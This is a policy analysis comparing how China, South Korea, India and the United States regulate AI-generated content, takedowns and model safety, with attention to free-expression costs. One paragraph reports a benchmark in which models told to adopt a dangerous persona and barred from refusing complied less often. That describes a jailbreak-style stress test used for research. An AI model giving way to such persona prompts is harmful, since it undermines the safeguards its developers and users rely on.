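CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that an earlier draft of the standard aimed mainly to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, although it also addressed some cybersecurity concerns. CSET is unsure how closely companies rushing to release new models will follow the standards. "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but officials use it for filing and testing, so companies have a strong reason to comply.

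### Political filtering in the models

In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, a Chinese research team (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models answer under these rules by asking them 2,303 questions in Chinese. Most of the questions came from an existing test suite for Chinese rules, and the team wrote 203 about the Chinese constitution. Three language models judged the answers, using guidance that legal experts had corrected.

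Chinese models complied more often in all six categories. The gap was widest on core socialist values and the constitution, and narrower on commercial matters such as copyright. One would expect this pattern if Chinese developers adjust political answers well beyond what ordinary safety requires.

In the overall scores, however, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 complied 98.3% of the time, slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%, while a small DeepSeek model complied 86.4% of the time. Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. But a high total is weak evidence of political censorship, because a refusal can count as compliance and several categories concern harms that developers everywhere try to avoid. The test also defines correct answers by Chinese rules, so a "non-compliant" answer may be true.

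Political compliance also seems harder to weaken in Chinese models. When the researchers told models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse, average compliance fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for the Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% for the others. The American government's comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones also suggests that politics affects the training of Chinese models. Neither study can isolate the effect of the safety assessment, because Chinese companies must also obey much older censorship laws.

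### Campaigns, summonses and detention

The CAC mainly acts against companies, while the police mainly pursue individuals, and both work through periodic campaigns. The largest campaign against AI misuse began in April 2026. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports that in the first phase authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, removed over 6 million items and took down nine open-source datasets. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that in the second phase they had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts by 2 September.

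These totals cover more than labelling violations, because the campaign also targeted violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. More specific figures are less certain. An earlier action against false information without AI labels affected 13,421 accounts, according to a headline from the same Hong Kong agency. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a much higher number, but it comes from an AI-written summary in an incident database.

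Regulators have also acted against large companies. In April 2026 the CAC found labelling failures in three products from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok: a video editor, an app for virtual characters and the image and video generator Dreamina. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the failures and penalised the staff responsible (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The CAC did not disclose the penalties, according to Reuters, so other companies cannot tell how severe they are.

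In May the CAC extended labelling beyond AI. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) describes an order that requires people to choose a category for a short video before publishing it. The categories include "AI-generated content", "fictional or dramatized content", "reposted content" and "personal opinions". Someone who films a real event can choose to have no label. An AI label discloses how a video was made, but this rule also makes people classify their own speech, and a speaker who presents an opinion as fact could be punished for choosing the wrong category. Authorities had already removed 520,000 short videos and penalised 68,000 accounts since January.

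When the CAC began a campaign against invented online personas on 30 September, it warned that labels such as "fictional" or "AI-generated" must not be used to avoid responsibility, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc chấn chỉnh việc xây dựng hình tượng giả*. This warning is reasonable for a fake doctor who sells medicine, but it also means that people who disclose AI use can still lose their accounts if an official dislikes the content.

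Individuals can face detention, administrative penalties or criminal charges, as well as the loss of their accounts. In March 2025, before the labelling measures applied, police detained a man for eight days for using AI to write and spread a rumour about a celebrity's gambling losses. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes several of 14 cases that police published in August. Two men had made fake videos of car crashes. Another had falsely claimed that a carmaker's official video was AI-made. No label on AI content could have prevented that accusation. Most people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

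### Unlabelled fakes and wrongly labelled artists

Qian found that AI companies generally label their output, but that labelling works less well once content leaves their services. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on the social network Rednote in February 2026, and Qian still found them there and on WeChat in early June, after a new campaign had begun. Neither took a random sample, so their findings can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, but they show that obvious violations remained easy to find on major platforms.

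The volume of content partly explains this. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to Qian. The 5.61 million items removed in the campaign's second phase equal about 4% of one day's video uploads, and many of those items were something other than unlabelled AI videos. Software that looks for traces of AI can't reliably find unlabelled content. Qian cites commercial detectors that recognised 91% of fully AI-made images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered.

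Companies and users also have reasons to avoid visible labels. Dreamina gives paying customers copies without them, which the rules permit if it keeps the required records. Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video service for foreign markets, adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove labels, despite the ban on removing them.

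Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* reports that platforms have restricted or removed original paintings, articles and videos after mistaking them for AI work. Some artists now livestream themselves working to prove they made their pictures. Chinese rules specify the height of a label's letters but set no binding standard for how accurately platforms must detect AI content, so platforms have little reason to avoid false alarms. Qian points out that wrong labels increase demand for ways to evade detection, including among honest creators.

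### What other governments could borrow

The system's main achievement is probably traceability. Suppose a Chinese consultancy made a video like the one of the mayor. If the video kept its original metadata, police could read the provider's code and the content number, then ask the provider which verified user had requested it. They could find a fraudster this way, but they could find someone who had mocked a Party official just as easily. The system is best at tracing people who don't try to hide, because a screen recording of the video would not carry the metadata.

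The harm to free expression is clearest where deception is not at issue. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc mạnh tay dọn rác mạng* reports that authorities punished several accounts in the 2026 campaign for distorting the characters and inventing bizarre, low-quality plots in AI versions of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*. Nobody would mistake a new Monkey King story for news, and a label would have removed any doubt, so officials were enforcing a view of how people should treat classic literature.

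Other governments could adopt several of the technical rules without this kind of control. They could require a common metadata format, so that every platform can read every provider's marks, but either omit the unique content number or bar providers from linking it to a user without a court order. Separate labels for confirmed and suspected AI content would also work elsewhere if platforms had to meet an accuracy standard and correct mistakes quickly. A ban on removing marks should apply only to malicious removal, as China's does, and preferably define malice.

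The limit on unnecessary refusals is a more surprising candidate. An independent laboratory could measure and publish how often a chatbot refuses lawful questions about politics, which might encourage companies to filter less. But governments should not make the score a condition of release, because that would give officials much the same power as the CAC has.

A government that protects free expression could not copy the political part of the safety assessment, or a duty to verify the identity of everyone who uses an AI tool. It would also lack some of the CAC's enforcement powers, such as mass removals of lawful content and penalties without published reasons. Compliance with its labelling rules might therefore be lower than in China. But unlabelled AI videos remained easy to find in China even though the CAC had those powers, so the difference may be fairly small.

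## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its separate law on false information

South Korea puts model safety requirements and AI labelling in one law, as the EU does, and deals with false information in another. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. An amendment to the information and communications network law, which lets courts award heavy damages for false or manipulated information, took effect on 7 July that year. The Act's duties depend on what an AI system can do, where a company uses it, or whether AI made a piece of content, while the amendment's duties depend on whether the content is true.

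### Safety duties that at first covered almost nobody

The Act's strictest safety duties apply to developers of "high-performance" models. Andrew Eichen explains in an article for the privacy association IAPP that a model qualifies only if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's threshold), it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it is capable of widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

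The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must do the assessment and update it every quarter. The developer must also report any safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours. The ministry's examples of incidents include "harmful or illegal outputs", which could cover false content. But an incident must also have a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety, so an ordinary false answer from a chatbot should not count.

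In January the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met all three conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so this assessment may well be out of date.

Other duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in ten listed areas, such as health care, nuclear power, hiring and lending. Companies must manage risks, explain results, keep records and have people supervise the system. They decide themselves whether a system qualifies, and can ask the ministry if unsure. A hiring tool will generally fall outside the category if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision.

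The government said in January that no domestic service was high-impact either. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reported that companies had made only about ten requests for confirmation by September. The ministry was by then rewriting its guidelines, with a target of January 2027. If the government was right, the Act was in practice a labelling law at first.

The ten areas do not include publishing or moderating posts. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), Seungmin Helen Lee of the cybersecurity firm Next Peak suggests defining high-impact risks separately for each use, and gives misinformation from an AI system used by a news agency as an example. That would bring the accuracy of journalism under a safety law, which the current Act avoids doing.

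### When a hidden mark is enough

The labelling duties apply to companies that provide AI products or services to users. They vary with the kind of output and whether it leaves the service.

| Output | What the service must do |
|---|---|
| Content that stays inside the service, such as a chatbot's answer | Label the output or put a notice in the interface |
| Ordinary content that users can download or share | Label the output itself. A watermark or metadata is enough if the service also gives users a one-time notice they can read |
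| Realistic sound, images or video | Add a notice that people can see or hear |
| Realistic content in an artistic or creative work | Add a less intrusive notice if a prominent one would spoil the work |
| Content that is obviously AI-made | Nothing |

The Act defines a deepfake as virtual sound, images or video that people would find difficult to distinguish from reality, whether or not the content shows a real person or deceives anyone. The ministry's guidelines require a logo throughout an AI-generated video, which is stricter than the Chinese minimum of two seconds. Even a short clip cut from the mayor's video would therefore keep its logo. However, the logo also intrudes on the picture for the whole video, even in videos that nobody would use to mislead.

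A company counts as an operator if it develops AI or uses it to provide a product or service to others. The consultancy that made the mayor's video would seem to be only a user, because it supplies a video and not an AI service. The labelling duty would then fall on the company behind the video generator. The rules also exclude personal and non-commercial uses of generative AI. They burden speakers less than the European system, which would require the consultancy itself to label the video. But the generator adds its logo before anyone knows how the video will be used, and the company behind it can't easily tell whether a customer is making satire, an advertisement or a forgery. The lighter treatment of artistic works therefore depends heavily on how the company designs the generator.

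The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which Lee considers too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies. Cooley, a law firm, lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying the ministry's orders or refusing an inspection. The duties already apply, but the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally defer investigations and fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

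So far the Act has produced more proposals for change than enforcement. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August (Ahn, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction or an AI-made background, from labelling. Another would make developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service companies for visible labels. A third would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors consider the present rules inadequate for the most capable systems.

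### What the amendment prohibits

South Korea's parliament passed an amendment on false and manipulated information on 24 December 2025. According to the law firm BKL's summary, *Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025), the amendment defines false information as content that is wholly or partly untrue, and manipulated information as content altered to make people believe it is factual. Neither definition mentions AI, so the rules can apply to a typed rumour as well as a deepfake.

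Distributing such content online is illegal only if the person knows that it is false or manipulated and intends to harm others or make an unjust profit. The content must also infringe somebody's personal or property rights, or the public interest. Satire and parody are exempt.

Courts can order people who publish as a business to pay up to five times the proven loss. The government's decree limits this group to those who earn revenue from their posts, have posted at least three items in the past three months, and have either 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 monthly views. The media regulator can also fine a commercial publisher up to 1 billion won (about $656,000) for distributing, at least twice, information that a court has found illegal, false or manipulated in a final ruling. This maximum is about 33 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

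The amendment provides for ordinary damages even when someone spreads false information through negligence. If the loss is hard to calculate, a court can award up to 50 million won. Koreans could already sue for defamation and other harm, so it isn't clear how much this adds, but the strict conditions about knowledge and intent do not protect a careless speaker from every claim.

The amendment includes some protections for critics. It exempts public-interest reporting from the fivefold damages and lets defendants ask for an early ruling that a claim is an abusive attempt to silence criticism. If a court dismisses an abusive claim by a public figure, such as an election candidate, a senior official or the head of a large company, it must publicise the dismissal. The new liability and complaint rules also exclude true but damaging statements, although Korean criminal law still punishes some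 of them as defamation.

### What platforms must do

The platform duties apply to services with at least 1 million daily users that let people share information with one another. BKL's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Network Act* (2026) explains that the government had expected to cover 15 companies but excluded search and shopping services. Park's *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law* (2026) reports that the regulator named eight on 8 July: Google, Meta, TikTok, X and the Korean services Naver, Kakao, Nate and DC Inside.

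These companies must accept complaints about false information, adopt policies for handling them, and publish a report every six months. A person who complains must give a name, the location of the post, reasons and evidence. The platform may then delete or block the post, limit its reach, stop it earning money, suspend the account or dismiss the complaint. Some news reports describe removal as compulsory, but BKL's summary of the amendment presents it as one option among several.

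If the platform can't establish the facts, it can rely on an outside fact-checking organisation. The platform must explain its decision to both sides, who then have six months to object and can seek mediation, according to the regulator in The Korea Times' *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force* (2026). The regulator can order platforms to remove illegal hate speech, but not content that is merely false.

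### Censorship by whom?

AP's *South Korean law targeting ‘fake news’ takes effect as journalist groups raise concerns* (2026) reports that the Journalists Association of Korea warned of an "unavoidable chilling effect" if news organisations repeatedly face large claims. The Seoul Foreign Correspondents' Club was also concerned. The exemption for public-interest reporting only partly answers the objection, because a newspaper that wins in court still has to pay lawyers and spend months defending its story.

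The American government objected within a week of the vote. *Sensible or suppressive?* (Seo, 2026) reports that Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, argued that victims should have civil remedies and that regulators should not receive a licence for viewpoint-based censorship. The State Department added that the law would harm American platforms. Rogers' argument does not fit the amendment well, because the amendment's main sanction is a civil remedy and the regulator does not decide what is false. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, made a better objection. It feared that the government could use its supervision of platforms to pressure them into suppressing inconvenient content.

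The ruling Democratic Party says the law is necessary because false information threatens democracy. A recent example is President Yoon Suk Yeol's defence of his brief imposition of martial law in December 2024, which relied on unsubstantiated claims of election fraud that had circulated on YouTube. Ryu Shin-hwan, a member of the regulator, rejected the charge of censorship in *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship* (Lee So-hyun, 2026), saying that the law targets malicious people who profit from falsehoods, that platforms and fact-checkers make the decisions, and that platforms do not have to pay the fivefold damages.

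Ryu's reply, like the European Commission's defence of the Digital Services Act, doesn't settle whether platforms will delete too much. JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026) reports that the industry's self-regulatory body tells platforms to treat content as prohibited only if it meets all the conditions, including knowledge and intent. Those two conditions narrow the law most in court, where judges can examine messages and witnesses to find out what a speaker knew. They are also the hardest for a platform to apply, because a moderator usually has only the post and a complaint from someone who wants it removed.

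Even judges with evidence from both sides can find it difficult to decide whether a claim is false. In November a Seoul court considered a request to remove 45 YouTube videos about the actor Kim Soo-hyun. The videos' publisher was on trial over allegedly false claims, and the charges include the use of AI-generated audio, according to The Standard's *South Korean law targeting false online information takes effect*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Court tells Kim Soo-hyun to narrow YouTube video removal request* reports that the court doubted it could find the claims false while the trial continued, and said that deleting whole videos would need special circumstances that outweighed free expression. A platform that receives a complaint about the same videos may delete them without waiting for the verdict.

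It is still unknown how often platforms remove lawful posts. Joo Jin-woo, an opposition member of parliament, says one of his videos criticising the government was deleted. On 18 November he announced a constitutional complaint in the name of 86,934 people, according to SBS's *국민의힘 주진우, '입틀막법' 집단 헌법소송 제기* (2026). One politician's account can't show how common such removals are, but the platforms' six-monthly reports should at least show how many complaints end in removal.

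The Constitutional Court has not yet ruled on whether the amendment is constitutional. In July it dismissed a lawyer's complaint at the preliminary stage, according to Segye Ilbo's *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하* (2026). Opponents have a useful precedent from 2010, when the court struck down a provision that punished false communications intended to harm the public interest. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Revisions to the Information and Communications Network Act threaten freedom of expression* (2026), a Korea University professor argues that the amendment probably also restricts speech more than necessary, because terms such as "improper benefit" and "public interest" are unclear. A challenge could still fail, because the amendment requires both bad intent and an infringement of rights or the public interest, and it exempts satire. Its reference to the public interest looks most at risk of being struck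 down.

### Whether separate laws contained the dispute

The mayor's video would come under both laws. The AI Basic Act would require the generator's operator to add a visible notice. The amendment would make the consultancy liable if it knew the promise was invented and it meant to damage the mayor. A third law bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. If the consultancy had hired an actor and used no AI, the amendment would still apply but the AI Basic Act would not. A visible AI notice might help the consultancy argue that it had not altered the video to mislead people, though the promise would still be false.

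Keeping the laws apart has protected the model safety requirements from the dispute over speech. Critics of the AI Basic Act mostly complain about vague definitions, the burden on small firms and weak protection for victims, and seldom about censorship. If the Constitutional Court struck down the amendment on false information, the Act's safety and labelling duties would remain. But this separation has not yet been tested hard, because the government has deferred fines under the Act until at least January 2027. Companies might object more strongly once it begins to impose them.

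Separating the two laws has brought speakers little benefit, because they face the same liability for falsehood as they would under a single statute. The AI Basic Act passed a year before the amendment, and liberal politicians had tried to pass similar rules on false information under earlier governments, so parliament did not move the dispute out of its AI law. The dispute would probably have happened even if South Korea had no AI law.

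The National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, recommends a separate online safety law, which could help speakers more. In September it warned that the amendment adds fivefold damages and penalties to existing criminal and administrative sanctions and lacks sufficient safeguards against excessive removal, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *입법조사처 "7·7 정통망법, 표현의 자유 위축 우려"*. Under the proposed law, platforms would assess risks and limit the recommendation or monetisation of harmful material, and the government would supervise afterwards. This would resemble the EU's Digital Services Act and reduce the need to judge individual posts, but platforms would still have to decide which lawful content to make less visible.

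## India's labelling rules and three-hour removal deadline

India has binding rules on synthetic media but only voluntary ones on the safety of AI models. The AI Governance Guidelines that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published in November 2025 advise against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws, companies' own commitments, a national database of AI incidents and a safety institute. They do not require developers to test models before release.

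The rules on content came three months later, on 10 February 2026, when MeitY published an amendment to the Information Technology Rules of 2021. The amendment took effect on 20 February and requires labels on realistic synthetic media. It also gives platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content of any kind once a court or an authorised official tells them to. The 2021 rules set the conditions for intermediary immunity in India. A platform that breaks them could face civil claims or criminal proceedings over what its users post, according to The Tech Portal's *India enforces '3-hour deadline' for social media takedowns under revised IT rules* (2026).

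### What needs a label

The labelling duty covers "synthetically generated information". According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, this means audio or visual content that is artificially or algorithmically created or altered using a computer, appears real, and shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. The definition excludes AI-written text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* notes. It could well include a forgery made by hand in photo-editing software, because it does not mention AI.

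Mondaq's *India's New IT Rules On Synthetic Media* lists three exclusions from the rules. The first covers good-faith editing that does not materially change the meaning, such as colour correction or noise reduction. The second covers documents, presentations, and training or research materials, unless they result in a false record. The third covers changes that only improve accessibility or quality, such as translation. None mentions satire. In *Deepfake media is a problem* (2026), Maheshwari and Majumdar object that the rules do not define "good faith", so parody and remixes may need labels. Unlike the European and South Korean rules, the amendment has no lighter disclosure requirement for realistic parody.

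A company that offers a tool for making such content must label the output prominently. It must also attach permanent metadata with a unique identifier that traces back to the tool, and must not let anyone remove the label or the metadata, according to Sourav (2026), in *India Notifies 2026 IT Rules to Regulate AI and Deepfakes*. The company must also use technical measures to stop people from making child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and deceptive impersonations. This is the closest the amendment comes to a model safety requirement, but it covers what a system depicts, not abilities such as hacking.

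Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains that large platforms, meaning those with more than 5 million registered users in India, have a further duty. They must ask every uploader whether the content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools before publication, and add a label if either the user or the tool confirms that it is. China's rules have separate wording for confirmed and suspected AI content, but India's use one label for both. If a detector wrongly flagged genuine footage of a riot, the platform would therefore label it synthetic without qualification.

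### What changed after the draft

The definition in MeitY's October 2025 draft covered any information created or altered with a computer that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". *Meity’s yet another definitional stretch* (2025), a commentary from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, warned that this could include practically everything on Instagram, even a real video with added music. The final definition leaves out text and requires a realistic person or event. Nanda's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* describes it as significantly expanded, but most of the added wording reduces what it covers.

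The draft also required a label to cover at least 10% of an image or fill the first 10% of an audio recording, according to the copy in *Indias New IT Rules 2025* (2025). On an upright phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the label would have been a band 192 pixels high across the whole width. In a ten-minute podcast, it would have taken up the first minute. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works with video, called the overlay impractical and asked for icons or similar marks. The final rules ask for a prominent label, but neither Sourav's rule-by-rule account nor Vikaspedia's mentions a minimum size, so the 10% requirement seems to have been dropped.

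Consultation therefore made the labelling rules considerably less intrusive, but it did much less for the removal rules. WITNESS had asked for due-process safeguards for takedowns, but the final amendment cut the time available for any such process. The three-hour limit was not in the October draft, so people who commented on that draft had no chance to address it, even though it affects more speech than any other part of the amendment.

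### Shorter deadlines for all content

The news explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* notes that the new limits apply to all content. A typed criticism of a minister is therefore subject to the same three-hour removal deadline as a deepfake.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or an authorised official's reasoned notice about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
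| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The change matters more now that many more officials can send notices. For years, only courts and two ministries could order removal, on narrow grounds such as national security and public order. The Supreme Court upheld the ministries' power in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, explains that the Court did so because the law limited the power to those grounds and required written reasons and a chance for affected speakers to be heard.

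In 2023 the government let federal and state agencies, including the police, send notices about content that is unlawful under any Indian law. Since 2024 a government website called Sahyog has passed these notices to platforms. Digital India, a government programme, says an amendment in force since November 2025 makes such removals more transparent, proportionate and accountable. MeitY cut the removal deadline three months after the amendment took effect.

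### What a platform can find out in three hours

Suppose police in an Indian state send a platform a notice calling the mayor's video a fake that threatens public order. Within three hours, the platform can confirm that the notice came through the official channel and names a legal provision. It can also find the post, have someone who speaks the language watch it, look for a watermark or provenance data, and compare it with content it has already removed.

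A watermark would show that AI was involved, but the video could still be lawful, for example if it were a labelled parody. If there were no watermark, the video could be fake, or it could be a genuine recording that the mayor would like to disown. To find out, the platform would need to ask the person who posted it for the original file, ask the mayor's office where the mayor was that day, and perhaps wait for a journalist to investigate. It would then need a lawyer to decide whether the video threatens public order, and it could not get a court's opinion within three hours.

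More staff would help only a little. Sinha reports government figures showing that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82% of them from state authorities. That is roughly 1,950 a day. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, about 120 people working eight-hour shifts could cover a day's notices for every platform in India. Companies of this size can afford that, but the reviewers still couldn't get the missing facts from a post and a police notice.

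A platform that cannot establish the facts about a post risks its immunity if it leaves up unlawful content, but loses only a little advertising and annoys a user if it removes a lawful post. Under the amendment's Rule 2(1B), a platform also does not lose its immunity by removing content in compliance with the rules, including with automated tools.

Suppose the first mistake is 1,000 times as expensive as the second, and q is the probability that the post is unlawful. Leaving it up is the cheaper choice only if

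1,000 × q < 1 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be below 1 in 1,001. A reviewer who is 95% sure that the mayor's video is lawful should still remove it. If the first mistake were only ten times as expensive, the limit would be 1 in 11, or about 9%, and the same video would stay up.

The ratio of 1,000 is invented, but it helps show how the deadline and the penalty work together. If the penalty were severe enough, a platform with a month to decide would also remove doubtful posts, but it could use that time to resolve some of the doubt and keep posts that proved clearly lawful. Maheshwari and Majumdar similarly predict that platforms will delete content to meet the deadline. They add that the rules push companies into quasi-judicial decisions, which the Supreme Court had tried to avoid in *Shreya Singhal* by requiring a court order or government notice first. Platforms do receive a notice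 under the present system, but the official who sends it may be a party to the dispute.

Platforms may meet the three-hour deadline without any human judgement. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) cites reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has connected its systems directly to Sahyog so that they process removal requests without employee review.

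### Removals since February

Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months, as Vengattil and Kalra report in *What is Modi's automated takedown law*. Meta attributes this 130-fold rise to Rule 4(4) rather than to the three-hour deadline, which is part of the same amendment. Large platforms previously had only to "endeavour" to use automated tools against content that authorities had already ordered removed. They must now use such tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to that content.

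Other figures suggest that official demands also rose. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in the same six months, its highest ever for India. Iyer reports nearly 200,000 government removal orders for March to July, up from 2,300 in roughly the year to October 2025. Sinha's figure for the same months is higher, at 298,000, possibly because one order can list several addresses. None of these figures shows how many items were synthetic or how many were lawful.

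The matching rule makes a hasty removal more harmful. If a platform wrongly takes down one genuine video to meet the deadline, its software must block every copy. A copy can also be lawful when the original was not. A fact-checker may repost the mayor's video to expose it, and software that compares only the images would treat the two posts the same.

Some of the blocked posts don't look like copies of anything unlawful. On 8 November a leader of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, posted a birthday greeting to a colleague with a photograph of the colleague beside Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. Meta blocked it the same day, according to Vengattil and Kalra's *Meta battles political storm in India as Congress party sues, stages protests*. Other blocked posts included a wedding invitation and a tribute to Gandhi's father. The Youth Congress suspects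 that Meta's system uses Gandhi's name and face as search terms. Meta says that it restricts only "100% identical copies" and that it is still refining the system. The photographs might have appeared earlier in posts that an authority ordered removed, but users can't check this because Meta's notices mention only "legal requirements".

The amendment does require human oversight of these tools and regular reviews of their accuracy and bias. If Meta or the government published those reviews, they could show how often the software blocks lawful posts.

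### The cases before the Delhi High Court

Two petitions challenge Rule 4(4). LiveLaw, a legal news service, filed the first after Instagram restricted three of its reels about Supreme Court proceedings in October. NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* reports that Instagram blocked two of them within 15 minutes of upload. Manu Jain, who runs the Youth Congress's social media, filed the second petition on 25 November.

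Jain argues that the rule goes beyond the powers in the Information Technology Act and lacks the safeguards the Supreme Court relied on in 2015. The argument seems strong when applied to posts that aren't true copies, because no authority has ever considered them. It is weaker for exact copies, since the government can reply that a second order about the same content would add nothing.

Meta did not defend its decisions on individual posts at the hearing on 3 December. Its lawyer argued that Jain should first have complained to the company's grievance officer and then to a government appeal committee, according to ANI's *Meta Challenges Youth Congress Plea Over Social Media Content Takedowns*. Jain's lawyer replied that the form for urgent complaints has no category for these posts. The ordinary complaint process can take seven days, a long delay for a party before an election, while the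 platform had to act on the original notice within three hours.

The court will hear both cases on 18 January 2027. Even if the challengers win on Rule 4(4), the three-hour limit and the labelling duties would remain. X is separately fighting the government in court over Sahyog, which X calls a "censorship portal".

### Immunity as political leverage

In March MeitY proposed a second amendment that would make its advice to platforms binding. Under the draft, platforms would keep their immunity only if they followed the ministry's written advisories and guidelines (MeitY, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments*, 2026). Each advisory would have to state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. The proposal would also extend government oversight of digital news to ordinary users' posts about current affairs.

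Iyer reports that in October, on the day of a large protest in Delhi against the head of the Election Commission, MeitY issued an advisory asking Meta to check that its recommendation system did not give users "disproportionate exposure" to a limited set of narratives. The next day Instagram restricted, in India, a reel with more than 11 million views that showed police trying to detain a woman. Nobody has established that the advisory caused the restriction. But if a platform's immunity depended on following such advisories, officials would have a say over which political views people see, a power that no labelling rule requires. Jain's petition challenges this advisory and another from two days earlier.

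Politicians have also used the threat to protect a post. After Meta briefly removed a reel by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a parliamentary committee warned that the company could lose its immunity unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Such warnings give companies good reason to be more careful about removing the prime minister's posts than the opposition's.

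### The case for speed, and narrower ways to get it

The government argues that people use cloned voices and faked videos for fraud, impersonation and harassment. It says these fakes can spread widely within hours in a country with more than a billion internet users, so much of the damage is done before a 36-hour limit expires. This argument is serious because a victim of a fake investment video can't easily get the money back, and a correction the day after an election is of little use.

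However, it justifies only part of the amendment. People who find intimate or impersonating images of themselves online can use the separate two-hour rule, so the general three-hour limit has to be justified by other content. The United States allows platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images. Some of the remaining content is also urgent, such as a fake video inciting a mob, but a disputed claim about a minister's finances usually isn't. MeitY could have kept the three-hour limit for fraud in progress and imminent violence, where delay does irreversible harm, and left 36 hours or more for the rest.

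For urgent cases in which the facts are unclear, a temporary hold would achieve most of what removal does. Within three hours, the platform would stop recommending the mayor's video and block further sharing. It would also tell the person who posted it who had complained and why. An independent body would then have, say, two days to confirm the order. If it did not, the hold would end automatically, so a mistake would last for days rather than indefinitely. A hold could still silence someone just before a vote, so the body would need to work faster during elections.

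The penalty could be narrower too. If a platform refused a notice in good faith and gave reasons, it could keep its immunity until a court or the independent body ruled against it. It would then have less reason to remove a post its own reviewers thought was almost certainly lawful. None of these changes would affect the labels, which don't depend on how quickly a platform must remove a post.

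## American election deepfake laws in court

An American state that copied India's removal rules would probably lose in court, because federal law protects platforms and the First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is false. More than 30 states have nevertheless passed laws on political deepfakes, according to PJ Media's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026), an article on a conservative opinion site. Federal courts have blocked at least four of these laws, though some of the rulings protect only the people and companies that sued. All four are information-integrity rules separate from any model safety requirements, so the rulings did not block any safety duties.

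### A parody and two California laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes on 17 September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Elon Musk's X later brought their own challenges.

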